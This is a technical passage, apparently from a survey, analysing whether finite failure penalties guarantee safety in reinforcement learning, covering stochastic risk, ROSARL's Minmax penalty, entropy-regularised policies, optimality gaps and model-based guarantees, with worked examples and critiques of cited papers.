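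The same idea works in the one-dimensional system. If the penalty grows as p · e^(t/τ), then at τ = 0.5 any p above 1/6 is sufficient, just as it is when the penalty applies at the edge. The agent must observe the time because the penalty depends on it, so Sue and colleagues include time in the state.

This formulation requires episodes of finite length, because the penalty would otherwise grow without bound, but it does not require a limit on the time to failure. A state counts as safe if the agent can delay failure until after the episode ends. Near the end of an episode, a state in which a car is about to hit a pedestrian can therefore count as safe.

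The values also become difficult for a network to learn. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a failure at the last step incurs a penalty of about 2.3 million, while a safe run has a discounted return of at most 100. Discounted to the start, a run that collects the maximum reward and fails at the last step totals about −0.004. To classify that run correctly, the network has to distinguish −0.004 from zero while training on targets in the millions.

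Sue and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the exact optimal values, so in practice they raised the threshold to compensate for errors. In a simulated driving task, they set it to 67.38. Over ten training runs, the filtered agents and agents with an ordinary large penalty were both safe in every test episode, so the experiment gives no evidence that the new reward is safer than a fixed penalty. The filtered agents had a higher average return, 7.1 compared with −2.1, but the results varied widely between runs. They also tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. The training simulator had a typical error of 15 degrees, and they had to raise the threshold to 90. The limb stayed within its limit, but they describe the filter as very conservative.

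El-Hajj and colleagues avoid growing penalties by discounting a signed margin instead of a sum of rewards. A positive discount never changes the margin's sign, so a late failure still produces a negative value. They develop the theory for reaching a target and state that it carries over to avoiding one. For the one-dimensional system at τ = 0.5, with the margin 2 − |x| still measured after failure, their method gives a value of zero throughout the kernel and −δ²/4 just beyond it. An overshoot of δ = 0.01 gives −0.000025, which has the correct sign but is so close to zero that a small error in the learned value could reverse it.

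### What a theorem would have to show

For an unsafe policy π that starts inside the kernel, let G(π) be its return before the penalty, ρ(π) its discounted risk, and V the best safe return from the same state. The policy is worse than the best safe one if

p > [G(π) − V]/ρ(π).

A finite sufficient penalty therefore exists exactly when this ratio is bounded above over all unsafe policies and all starting states in the kernel. A bounded time to failure keeps ρ away from zero, which bounds the ratio. In the one-dimensional system, ρ can be arbitrarily small, but the gain shrinks with it when τ is above 1.

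A theorem that settles the question for smooth systems would have to bound the ratio using quantities a designer can estimate, such as the discount time and the rate at which trajectories leave the edge of the kernel. Massiani and colleagues call for such conditions, which would depend on how the value function changes near the edge rather than only on its highest and lowest values.

Related mathematical results partly address this question. *Control problems on infinite horizon subject to time-dependent pure state constraints* (2023) proves that value functions are Lipschitz for discounted problems with a state constraint. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) studies penalties as an approximation to such constraints, also under Lipschitz dynamics. But proving that the penalised values approach the constrained ones would not show that a sufficient penalty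 exists. In the one-dimensional system at τ = 0.5, the two values differ at x = 1 by only about 1/(4p) for large p, yet the optimal policy fails at every p.

The theorem would also need a condition on the reward. If the reward in the example stopped increasing at x = 1, overshooting would bring no gain, and any positive penalty would be sufficient at every τ. If the reward jumped from 1 to 2 as soon as x passed 1, then as the overshoot shrank, the gain would approach τ and the discounted loss would approach zero, so no finite penalty would be sufficient, however long the discount time.

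## How randomness in the system or the policy changes the guarantee

The theorems on sufficient penalties compare every unsafe policy with one that never fails. When transitions are random, such a policy may not exist, as with the pedestrian who may walk into a stationary car. No penalty can then bring the risk to zero, and the size of the penalty determines how much reward the agent gives up to reduce the risk.

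### When the penalty becomes a price

Suppose a car makes a single trip past people who may step into the road. At a fraction u of its top speed it earns a reward of u, and the probability of a collision is 0.01 + 0.1u². The first term is the risk that remains at a standstill. With a failure penalty p, the agent maximises

u − p(0.01 + 0.1u²),

so for any p of 5 or more the best speed is u = 5/p.

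| Failure penalty p | Best speed u | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01025 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.0100025 |

In a deterministic system, a penalty far above the sufficient one leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but here every increase slows the car further. Setting p = 100 means accepting an extra 1% chance of a collision for one unit of reward, and setting p = 1,000 as a precaution produces a car that barely moves.

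Without the unavoidable 1% risk, standing still would be perfectly safe, but the best speed would still be 5/p. Every finite penalty would therefore leave some avoidable risk, even though collisions happen immediately and discounting has no effect.

The difficulty disappears if the car can choose only from the speeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The slowest of these above zero adds 0.1 to the reward and 0.001 to the risk, so any p above 100 makes the car stand still. In general, let ρ₀ be the lowest discounted risk that any policy can achieve from a given state, and G₀ the best return among policies with that risk. A riskier policy with return G and risk ρ is worse if

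p > (G − G₀)/(ρ − ρ₀).

As in the deterministic case, a finite penalty is enough exactly when this ratio has an upper limit. A fixed margin ensures a limit. If every riskier policy adds at least m to the risk, and returns differ by at most R, any p above R/m is enough. A limit can also exist without a margin. If the car's risk were 0.01 + 0.1u, any p above 10 would stop it, because the extra risk would shrink no faster than the extra reward.

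With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is always a margin in safety between the safest policies and the rest. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies planning problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal at low cost but may enter a state from which it can't reach the goal. The paper proves that when the penalty for entering such a state is above some finite value, the optimal policies are those most likely to reach the goal and, among them, those with the lowest cost.

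Their theorem does not specify how large that penalty must be. In one of their examples, the agent can reach the goal for certain at a cost of 3, or have an even chance of reaching it at a cost of 1. With a penalty of 4 for failing, both choices have an expected cost of 3, so an optimal policy may fail half the time. Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, but found a large enough value easy to guess, and 500 was enough in all 21 of their test problems.

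Kolobov and colleagues also distinguish failures that can be given a finite cost from those that cannot. Someone who may miss a concert because of a tight flight connection can weigh that risk against the price of the ticket. They treat the death of a climber on Everest, however, as having infinite cost. Every route carries some risk of death, so every plan has an infinite expected cost, and expected cost cannot be used to choose between plans. They therefore minimise the probability of failure first and compare costs only among the safest plans. Solving the problem this way took at least ten times as long as using a large finite penalty.

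### Low discounted risk, high probability of failure

An agent penalised heavily enough to minimise its discounted risk may still not minimise its probability of ever failing. Suppose a robot must choose once between two places to work. The first is permanently safe, but to reach it the robot must cross a bridge that collapses half the time. In the second, the robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, so it is certain to fall eventually. With γ = 0.99, the discounted risk is 0.495 for the first choice and about 0.09 for the second. If the task rewards are equal, the penalised robot chooses the second, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference.

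The preference reverses when γ exceeds about 0.999, where the discount time matches the average time before a fall. To choose γ, the designer would therefore need to know roughly how often the robot falls.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. They considered a designer who knows the states and actions but must choose the reward and discount factor before learning the transition probabilities. In their example, one action reaches a goal immediately with probability just below 1, and the other is certain to reach it but may take a very long time. For any reward and discount factor, some transition probabilities make the first action earn more, although the second is more likely to reach the goal. The result holds even if the reward depends on the agent's whole history, and they say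 the proof adapts easily to safety.

Under randomness, the guarantee can fail because future rewards are discounted. Without discounting, if the agent earns 1 per step until it fails and 0 afterwards, its expected average reward per step over infinite time equals its probability of never failing. Maximising that average gives the safest policy for any transition probabilities, but it does not measure task performance.

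Alur and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal probability of staying safe forever after a number of mistakes that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy and confidence required. An action that fails on average once in a million steps will usually look safe in a short trial, but an agent that repeats it forever is certain to fail eventually.

None of this affects a designer who demands zero risk in a system where zero risk is possible.

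### Extending the running charge to random transitions

Thomas and colleagues outline a stochastic version of their lemma in an appendix. They call an action safe if the agent can then keep its probability of ever failing below a chosen level b (p in their notation) by acting as cautiously as possible. They assume that after any other action, the agent fails within H steps with probability at least q, whatever it does.

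Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a failed agent pays C per step for ever. After a safe action, the agent can get a return of at least −bC/(1 − γ). After an unsafe one, it fails within H steps with probability at least q, so if C is large its return is at most

[q(1 − γ^H − Cγ^H) + (1 − q)]/(1 − γ).

The safe action is certain to be better if the first amount exceeds the second, that is, if

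C(qγ^H − b) > 1 − qγ^H.

The right-hand side is positive, so a penalty can satisfy the condition only if qγ^H is greater than b. But Thomas and colleagues note that q cannot exceed b, and γ^H is less than 1, so qγ^H is never greater than b and no penalty satisfies the condition.

The final formula hides the problem because it divides by qγ^H − b without requiring that to be positive, then takes the largest of three numbers, one of which is zero. With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and both b and q equal to 0.1, the divisor is negative, and the formula gives a penalty of about 1.24, which does not satisfy the inequality it was derived from.

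The reason q cannot exceed b is that an action with a risk of exactly b counts as unsafe. If no action has a risk close to b, the restriction disappears. The repair is to assume a gap, so that safe actions carry a risk of at most b, while every other action leads to failure within H steps with a probability q that is clearly higher. The same algebra then gives a valid bound as long as qγ^H is greater than b:

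C > (1 − qγ^H)/(qγ^H − b).

The table uses γ = 0.99, H = 10 and q = 0.5.

| Highest risk of a safe action, b | C must exceed | Equivalent one-off penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 156 |
| 0.4 | 10.5 | 1,050 |
| 0.45 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 0.46 | no C is enough | none |

The bound becomes useless before b reaches q. Discounting reduces the penalty for a failure ten steps away by almost 10%, but the proof allows for the safe action failing immediately, when the penalty is not discounted.

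Even the repaired bound covers only single actions. Suppose a machine can stop for good and earn nothing, keep running for a reward of 1 per step with a 0.5% chance of failure each time, or take a third action that fails half the time. Running for one more step and then stopping has a risk of 0.5%, so running counts as a safe action at b = 0.1. With C = 1.6, which satisfies the bound, the optimal policy is to keep running, because the reward per step is 1 and the expected penalty is about 0.8. Every action the machine takes is safe by the definition, yet it has a 99% chance of failing within 1,000 steps. Thomas and colleagues left experiments with random systems to future work.

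### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* derives a safety penalty from two properties of the environment when transitions are random. It considers undiscounted episodes that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and calls a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever state it starts from.

The *diameter* D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that are certain to finish. The *controllability* K measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two different policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. K is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. The *Minmax penalty* is then

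p = (R_max − R_min) · D/K,

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. (If this is smaller than −R_min, *ROSARL* uses −R_min instead.)

The same margin condition applies here. If zero lies between R_min and R_max, a riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in task reward over an episode. In some state, it also raises the probability of failure by at least K compared with the safest policy, so a penalty above the formula's value outweighs the gain.

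*ROSARL* illustrates the formula with a short chain of states. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and, in the other direction, two steps from the goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except the step into the unsafe state, which carries the safety penalty p instead. If the agent always moves as intended, its total penalty is 2 for reaching the goal and p for entering the unsafe state, so it heads for the goal only if p is above 2.

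Now suppose it slips with probability z. From the start, a slip sends it the opposite way, and in the intermediate state a slip leaves it where it is. For z below one half, D is 2 and K is 1 − 2z, so the formula gives 2/(1 − 2z). A comparison of the expected returns of the two starting actions shows that the agent actually needs only

p > [2 − 2z − z/(1 − z)]/(1 − 2z).

| Slip probability z | Minmax penalty | Penalty actually needed |
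|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 2.82 |

The formula's penalty is always sufficient here, but it becomes increasingly excessive as slips become more common. More slips make the two actions more alike in both reward and risk, and the formula includes only the change in risk.

*ROSARL* nevertheless claims that its penalty is the smallest possible, meaning that any smaller one makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward. The table and one of the paper's plots contradict this. In the plot, a penalty of 1/K, half the Minmax value, was enough when z was close to one half. A simpler counterexample is a single choice between a safe ending and an unsafe one, with task rewards between 0 and 1. D and K are both 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 1. But a penalty of 0.5 also works, since the safe ending never earns less than zero. If the safe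 ending earns 1, the agent needs no penalty.

For continuous control, the definition of K is a bigger obstacle. K is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the formula then gives no finite penalty. For example, a car that can stop in time by braking slightly earlier or later has two such policies. A deterministic maze with two safe routes also has K = 0, although *ROSARL* states that deterministic tasks have K = 1. Even in the chain, both actions have the same effect in the intermediate state, so the paper gets a positive K only by ignoring policies that differ there.

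One could instead compare the safest policies only with less safe ones. In a finite problem, K would then be positive and the argument for sufficiency would still hold. With continuous actions, K could be zero, because some policies may be riskier than the safest by arbitrarily small amounts, as in the example of choosing a car's speed.

Later versions make weaker claims. A 2024 poster on *ROSARL* redefines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe for all task rewards. The diameter and controllability now only bound this penalty from below and above, and the poster states that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), the agent learns the penalty from its own value estimates, and the abstract does not claim that it is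 the smallest possible.

### Learning the penalty from value estimates

The learning rule is the same in the 2023 and 2026 versions. The agent keeps track of the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far, V_max and V_min. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with

−(V_max − V_min),

or with the lowest reward seen so far, if that is lower. The rule works with any algorithm that estimates values, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

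The rule uses V_max − V_min in place of (R_max − R_min)D and omits K. *ROSARL* argues that K is 1 in deterministic tasks, and that in random tasks accidental failures lower the agent's value estimates, which leads it to raise the penalty and so compensates for omitting K.

This feedback can raise the penalty well above V_max. Suppose the agent fails on the next step from some state with probability f, and other rewards there are negligible. With a penalty of p, the value of that state is about −fp, so the rule raises the penalty to V_max + fp. Repeated updates bring it to V_max/(1 − f), which is twice V_max for f = 0.5 and ten times V_max for f = 0.9. If failure on the next step is certain, as it is at the end of any unavoidable crash, the penalty never converges. Like a multiplier with a cost limit of zero, it can only increase, and it rises by V_max each time the value estimate reflects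 the last increase, for as long as the agent keeps visiting such states.

*ROSARL* tested the rule on a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one with probability 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The learned penalty grew with this probability, and the agents took longer, safer routes. They still failed more often as the randomness increased, because they started next to the lava. The grid had no momentum, so there were no states from which a crash was already unavoidable.

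### Policies that never rule out an action

Randomness can also come from the policy itself. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm mentioned earlier that rewards random actions, adds α times the policy's *entropy* to the reward at each step. Entropy is zero if the agent is certain to take one particular action and reaches its maximum, ln n, if it chooses among n actions with equal probability. The weight α is called the *temperature*. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

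e^(q(s, a)/α),

where q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s, including future entropy. This is positive for every action, however bad. Whenever an unsafe action is available, the optimal policy therefore sometimes takes it, even in a deterministic system.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and an unsafe one that earns 1 but incurs the penalty p at once, and either choice ends the episode. It picks the unsafe action with probability

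1/(1 + e^((p−1)/α)).

At α = 1, a penalty of 10 reduces the chance of failure in each episode to about 0.00012, which still gives a 12% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes. A penalty of 20 reduces it to about six in a billion. At α = 10, a penalty of 10 leaves a 29% chance of failure in each episode, and reducing that to 0.00012 requires a penalty of 91. To keep the chance of failure the same, the penalty has to grow with the temperature α.

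Massiani and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result. For any temperature and any δ above zero, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy gives each unsafe action a probability of at most δ while the agent is in the viability kernel. A large enough penalty also brings the probabilities of the safe actions arbitrarily close to those of the best policy that never takes an unsafe action.

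As a corollary, the policy that always takes the most likely action is completely safe above a finite penalty. With n actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so it cannot be unsafe if δ is below 1/n. Engineers can therefore recover an exact guarantee from a random policy by switching off its randomness after training, as they often do for deployment.

Both results assume deterministic transitions and finite sets of states and actions. The car example shows how the guarantee can fail when those sets are not finite. As the car gets closer to the edge of the viability kernel, the range of accelerations that still lets it stop in time narrows, until only full braking works at the edge itself. A policy that spreads its probability over a continuous range gives almost none of it to a narrow enough interval unless the difference in value is enormous. So for any fixed penalty,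 the agent will almost certainly take an unsafe action in states close enough to the edge.

### Temperature as a safety margin

An agent that values entropy also has a reason to stay away from that edge. If it has to avoid unsafe actions, its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. This makes states with few safe actions, and states that lead to them, less attractive.

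Massiani and colleagues show this on a grid where an agent has to walk past a cliff to reach its target. It receives a reward of -1 per step until it arrives. At low temperatures, its most likely path runs close to the cliff. At higher temperatures, the path is longer and stays further from the cliff. If the agent maximises entropy alone, it moves from the left side of the grid to the top-left corner, far from the cliff, instead of going to the target.

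In a version where the agent can fall off the cliff, a high enough temperature α overcomes any fixed penalty. One reason is that the agent keeps receiving an entropy bonus after it falls, worth up to about 28α with four actions and the discount factor of 0.95 used here. Ending the episode at failure removes this bonus, which Massiani and colleagues describe as an additional penalty that grows automatically with the temperature. With continuous actions, ending the episode can instead benefit the agent, because a policy concentrated on a narrow range of actions has negative entropy and would otherwise keep accumulating losses.

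They also trained SAC agents on two simulated robots, the pendulum described earlier and a one-legged hopper that fails if it leaves a healthy upright posture. For each temperature, they trained 25 agents without disturbances. They then tested each agent for 100 episodes, using its most likely action at each step and adding a random disturbance to every motor command. The pendulum accepts commands from −2 to 2 and the hopper from −1 to 1, so the largest disturbances were as big as the strongest commands. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a failure.

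| Temperature α | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, up to ±1 | Pendulum, up to ±2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, up to ±0.5 | Hopper, up to ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 16 | 0 | 93 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 100 | 54 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 66 | 96 | 95 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 89 | 83 | 48 |

In the pendulum experiments, raising the temperature clearly helped up to about 0.9. Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to vertical, which earned less reward but left more room to recover from a disturbance. No theorem in the paper covers these disturbances, and Massiani and colleagues leave a precise account of the effect to future work. They kept the penalty fixed for each robot while varying the temperature, so the experiments do not show how much of the safety came from the penalty.

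Lowering the temperature towards zero during training is common practice. It would reduce the random unsafe actions, but it would also remove the incentive to keep a margin. Massiani and colleagues advise against it where robustness matters.

The hopper results are less consistent. At high temperatures, some agents learned to hop slowly and others to stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy. Success rates also varied widely between training runs, which Massiani and colleagues attribute to suboptimal solutions found during learning. The penalty for a fall is 500 in the main text but 300 in the list of settings. Agents trained at a temperature of 1.0 fell in 11% of episodes, even though the simulator was deterministic and they always took their most likely action.

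## Whether training comes close enough to the optimal policy

The hoppers fell in a deterministic simulator, which may mean that training did not find the optimal policy. A designer therefore needs to know how safe a policy is when its optimality gap ε, the shortfall in penalised return, is small but not zero.

### What near-optimality guarantees

Take a state x in the viability kernel. Let V(x) be the best return of any safe policy from x, and G_max the largest task return that any policy could get. Safe policies never pay the penalty, so the best penalised return from x is at least V(x). A policy with gap ε therefore satisfies

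(task return) − pρ ≥ V(x) − ε.

Its task return is at most G_max, which gives

ρ ≤ (G_max − V(x) + ε)/p.

This bound follows directly from Massiani and colleagues' definitions of discounted risk and the penalised problem. Unlike their theorem, it does not require a limit on the time to failure.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, G_max − V(x) is at most 100. The table uses 100 and compares a gap that stays at 10 with one that grows in proportion to the penalty. The last column assumes that the system and the policy are deterministic, so a failure at step T gives ρ = γᵀ.

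| Penalty p | Gap ε | Upper limit on ρ | Earliest possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.11 | step 220 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0011 | step 678 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.000011 | step 1,137 |
| 1,000 | 1% of p | 0.11 | step 220 |
| 100,000 | 1% of p | 0.011 | step 449 |
| 10,000,000 | 1% of p | 0.01001 | step 459 |

With a fixed gap, making the penalty 100 times larger eventually makes the limit on ρ 100 times smaller, but postpones the earliest possible failure by only about 458 steps. If the gap instead grows with the penalty and stays at 1% of it, the limit never falls below 0.01. A crash at step 500 counts as only 0.0066 towards ρ, so no penalty, however large, can rule it out.

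For a policy with some randomness, the probability of failing by step T is at most ρ/γᵀ, where ρ is the discounted risk and γ is the discount factor. If the discounted risk is 0.0011, that probability is at most about 0.3% by step 100 and 17% by step 500. From step 678 onwards, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability.

The bound improves if a sufficient penalty p* exists. At p*, no policy has a higher penalised return than V(x), so an unsafe policy's task return can exceed V(x) by at most p*ρ. Using this in place of G_max gives

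ρ ≤ ε/(p − p*), for any p above p*.

With p* = 200 and ε = 10, a penalty p of 1,000 limits ρ to 0.0125 instead of 0.11. But if ε is 1% of p, the limit cannot fall below 0.01, however large p is.

Both bounds use the gap at state x, but training usually maximises the average return over many starting states. The average gap can be 10 even if the gap is 10,000 at one starting state in a thousand.

### Penalising interventions instead of failures

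In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) prove a bound of the same form with p* = 0. During training, their method SAILR hands control to a backup policy whenever the agent proposes an action that looks riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a set threshold. The learning algorithm treats each intervention as the end of the episode, with a penalty R. After training, the engineer removes the backup policy. The discounted risk of the trained policy is then at most

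(its discounted risk with the backup policy in place) + ε/R.

Any positive penalty R is enough to make the optimal policy avoid interventions, because every state has at least one action that doesn't trigger one and because the penalty arrives immediately, so the agent cannot collect rewards between the mistake and the penalty. Rewards are never negative, so continuing is always at least as good as the zero that follows an intervention. Wagener and colleagues show that if every action in some states triggered an intervention, an optimal policy might incur a penalty of any finite size, because the rewards earned on the way to those states could make up for it.

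Their main theorem uses R = 1, which demands very accurate training. With returns of up to 100, keeping the added risk below 1% requires an ε below 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of the range. A larger R relaxes this requirement but weakens the guarantee on performance. Compared with any other policy, the trained one may lose up to

[R + 1/(1 − γ)] · P + ε,

where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention. For P = 1% and γ = 0.99, the first term is about 1 at R = 1 and 11 at R = 1,000. A penalty on actual failures has no such cost when the comparison is with the best safe policy, which never fails. But an overcautious backup policy may intervene against good policies too.

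The theorem holds for any learning algorithm that reaches a gap of ε, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the ε that PPO, the algorithm used in the paper's experiments, would reach.

### Why the gap may grow with the penalty

Dividing every reward by p leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The penalty for a failure becomes 1, and the task rewards become very small. Suppose training can bring this rescaled return to within 0.01 of the best. In the original units, the gap ε can then be as large as 0.01p, so it grows with p and the limit on risk stops falling. To keep ε at 10 while p rises from 1,000 to 100,000, training would have to bring the rescaled return to within 0.0001 of the best, which is 100 times closer.

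This argument is only about scale, because the relative accuracy need not stay the same. There are also four specific reasons to doubt that training comes close enough to the optimal policy, though the evidence for them varies in quality.

### Jumps in value at the edge of the kernel

When failures follow quickly, the value function jumps at the edge of the viability kernel. For the car at 16 m/s with p = 1,000, the value is positive just over 16 metres from the pedestrian and about −800 just under 16 metres. An ordinary neural network's output is continuous, so it must pass through the values in between, and its error near the edge must reach at least half the jump, or about 400. This minimum error grows in proportion to the penalty. A larger network can narrow the band where the error is large but cannot eliminate it.

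*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) notes that practically all critics in reinforcement learning are continuous in this way. According to *CACTO-BIC* (2026), critics tend to make larger errors near such jumps. Its method uses a second network to predict where the critic is uncertain and starts new training runs there.

*One for All* (2026) reports that, on a simulated pick-and-place task whose value function has large jumps, a fully trained model still had one-step errors of about 10, compared with values of about 100. The errors were close to zero early in the episode and grew later. Rescaling the rewards helped. However, the model was a transformer that learns from examples in its input, and the jumps came from the task reward rather than a safety penalty.

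The type of network also affects how accurate the learned value function is. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compares two methods of learning a reachability value, rather than a penalised return, for a quadrotor that must avoid hitting a gate. A network built from sine waves produced ripples and missed the true value function near the gate, while a piecewise-linear network learned the boundary stably.

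It is hard to choose a discount factor γ that keeps both training stable and the penalty effective. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reports that a high γ can make the value function discontinuous, which destabilises learning and leads to suboptimal solutions. In its drone-racing and highway experiments, γ = 0.95 avoided this. But, as shown earlier, a lower γ raises the penalty needed to prevent slow failures and can mean that no finite penalty is enough.

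A designer can make the drop in value smaller by treating a collision as a delay. *ReBound* (2026) does this for agile driving by letting the car recover and continue. If the car receives a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and recovery takes 10 steps, a collision reduces its return by about 10, instead of the 100 it would lose if the episode ended. The smaller drop makes the value function easier to learn, but it also makes the collision a much weaker deterrent.

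Errors of this kind are dangerous if they reverse the ranking of a safe and an unsafe action. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) found such a reversal in a simulated auction. The most profitable bid is just above the winning threshold, much as the car's fastest safe route runs along the edge of the kernel. A slightly lower bid wins nothing. At one learning rate, all three actor-critic runs improved, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. Near one collapse, the critic's errors had reversed the ranking of bids on either side of the threshold.

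The auction is only an analogy, since a losing bid costs nothing and a crash incurs the penalty p. Kumar and colleagues also found that limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse in every run of a simpler algorithm, although some actor-critic runs still collapsed.

### Rare failures and large errors

Suppose a policy fails in 0.1% of its runs, and ignore discounting. A penalty of p = 1,000 lowers the average return by 1 but adds a standard deviation of about 32. Measuring the average with a standard error of 1 then takes about 1,000 runs, or about 10 million if p = 100,000. An algorithm with fewer runs cannot detect whether a change to the policy improved the task return by 1, so it may end with a policy far worse than the best safe one.

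Massiani and colleagues did not test their warning that a very large penalty makes the numerical problem harder to solve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) varied the weight of a penalty on unsafe actions. A separate critic learned to predict this penalty, and the weight strongly affected how stably it learned, but the best setting depended on the task. On a pendulum, every weight worked. On a quadrotor, only the higher weights gave stable learning and fewer corrections by a safety filter. On a navigation task with an obstacle always between start and goal, a low weight worked best. Since the filter corrected unsafe actions before they could cause a failure, these results apply only indirectly to a failure penalty.

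### Avoiding too much

An agent that receives a large penalty early in training may learn to avoid everything associated with it. *Trajectory First* (2025) tested this by sharply increasing the collision penalties for a robot that had to press a button. Agents trained with an existing method, Domino, avoided all contact with the button and received almost no reward. Agents that started from good trajectories solved the task under the same penalties. The Domino agents therefore fell short of the optimal penalised return by at least the difference between the two groups' returns.

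This kind of gap reduces performance without making the agent unsafe. For example, a robot that touches nothing has a large ε but no collisions. The bound on ρ is far too pessimistic for such a robot because it allows for all of ε coming from added risk.

Large penalties also do not reliably produce wide safety margins. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that had to steer around pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in contact. Raising the penalty to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs each, did not reproduce the clearance that agents achieved when the reward included a potential field around the pillars. The paper adds that a very large penalty might overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal, but it did not test penalties above 10.

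### Failures that drop out of the training data

As an agent fails less often, it collects fewer examples of failure. Many algorithms train on a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience in which new steps replace old ones. If the buffer holds a million steps and the agent fails once every 10,000, it contains about 100 failures. If the agent improves to one failure every 10 million steps, the buffer usually contains none. The size of the penalty then makes no difference, because no training example includes it, and further updates may raise the estimated values of dangerous states again.

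Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) described this cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. In their simplest test, a player on a hill moves left or right by about 1% of the hill's width each turn. The reward increases with height, but a player who goes too far falls off. A deep Q-network, which estimates Q with a neural network and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, quickly learned to turn back before falling. With further training, it began always moving uphill and fell again.

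Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, drawn from separate stores, so examples of danger never become rare. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of the prediction from the Q-network's training target. On the hill, where the second network treated the last five steps before a fall as dangerous, every agent trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs. On a task with a pole balanced on a cart, they used 20 steps, because five steps before a fall the agent could no longer save the pole.

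Two details weaken the case against penalties. Lipton and colleagues state that large negative rewards do not solve the problem, but in the two toy tasks, as they describe them, failure ends the episode without an additional penalty. They also found that training on the stored catastrophes more often did not help, although it should have if a shortage of examples were the whole explanation.

More recent studies measure forgetting when conditions change. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that agents trained with CPO, an algorithm for constrained problems, forgot more than agents trained with a method designed to preserve earlier skills. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) also found high levels of forgetting in current safe methods. A method that combined safety with protection against forgetting had the lowest safety cost in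 one set of tests, but it also earned less reward. Neither study tested whether agents forget failures within a single unchanging task, or whether a larger penalty makes this more likely.

### A theorem for a learned model

Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty ensures safety when the controller is a neural network. One difficulty is that a network only approximately satisfies the equation linking the values of successive states. Thomas and colleagues address a different source of error, which is that the agent does not know the true dynamics. They prove a safety result for an agent that plans with a learned model.

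The model gives a set T̂(s, a) of possible next states for each state and action. Thomas and colleagues call it *calibrated* if the set always contains the true next state. They then define a cautious Q, which assumes that the worst of these possibilities always happens:

Q_low(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [max over a′ of Q_low(s′, a′)].

As before, a failed agent receives a penalty of C at every step. The right-hand side is called the *Bellmin operator* (from "Bellman" and "min"). Applying it to any two candidate functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so repeated application converges to a single solution. Since the true next state is always among the possibilities, Q_low is never higher than the true Q.

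If C satisfies their earlier lemma, every unsafe action has a true Q below r_min/(1 − γ), and therefore a Q_low below it too. The theorem follows: if any action in a state has

Q_low(s, a) ≥ r_min/(1 − γ),

then the action with the highest Q_low in that state is safe.

Suppose the car's model gives a range of 6 to 8 m/s² for full braking. From 16 m/s, the worst-case stopping distance is 21.3 metres and the true distance is 16 metres. With 22 metres to stop in, the car can stop even in the worst case, so the condition holds and the chosen action is safe. With 20 metres, the real car can still stop, but no action meets the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

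The theorem covers one action at a time, and its condition must hold again in the next state. Thomas and colleagues expect the condition to fail far from the states the agent has visited, because the model's sets of predicted next states would have to be very large there to guarantee that they include the true one. They consider it plausible that the condition holds for states in the replay buffer.

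### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

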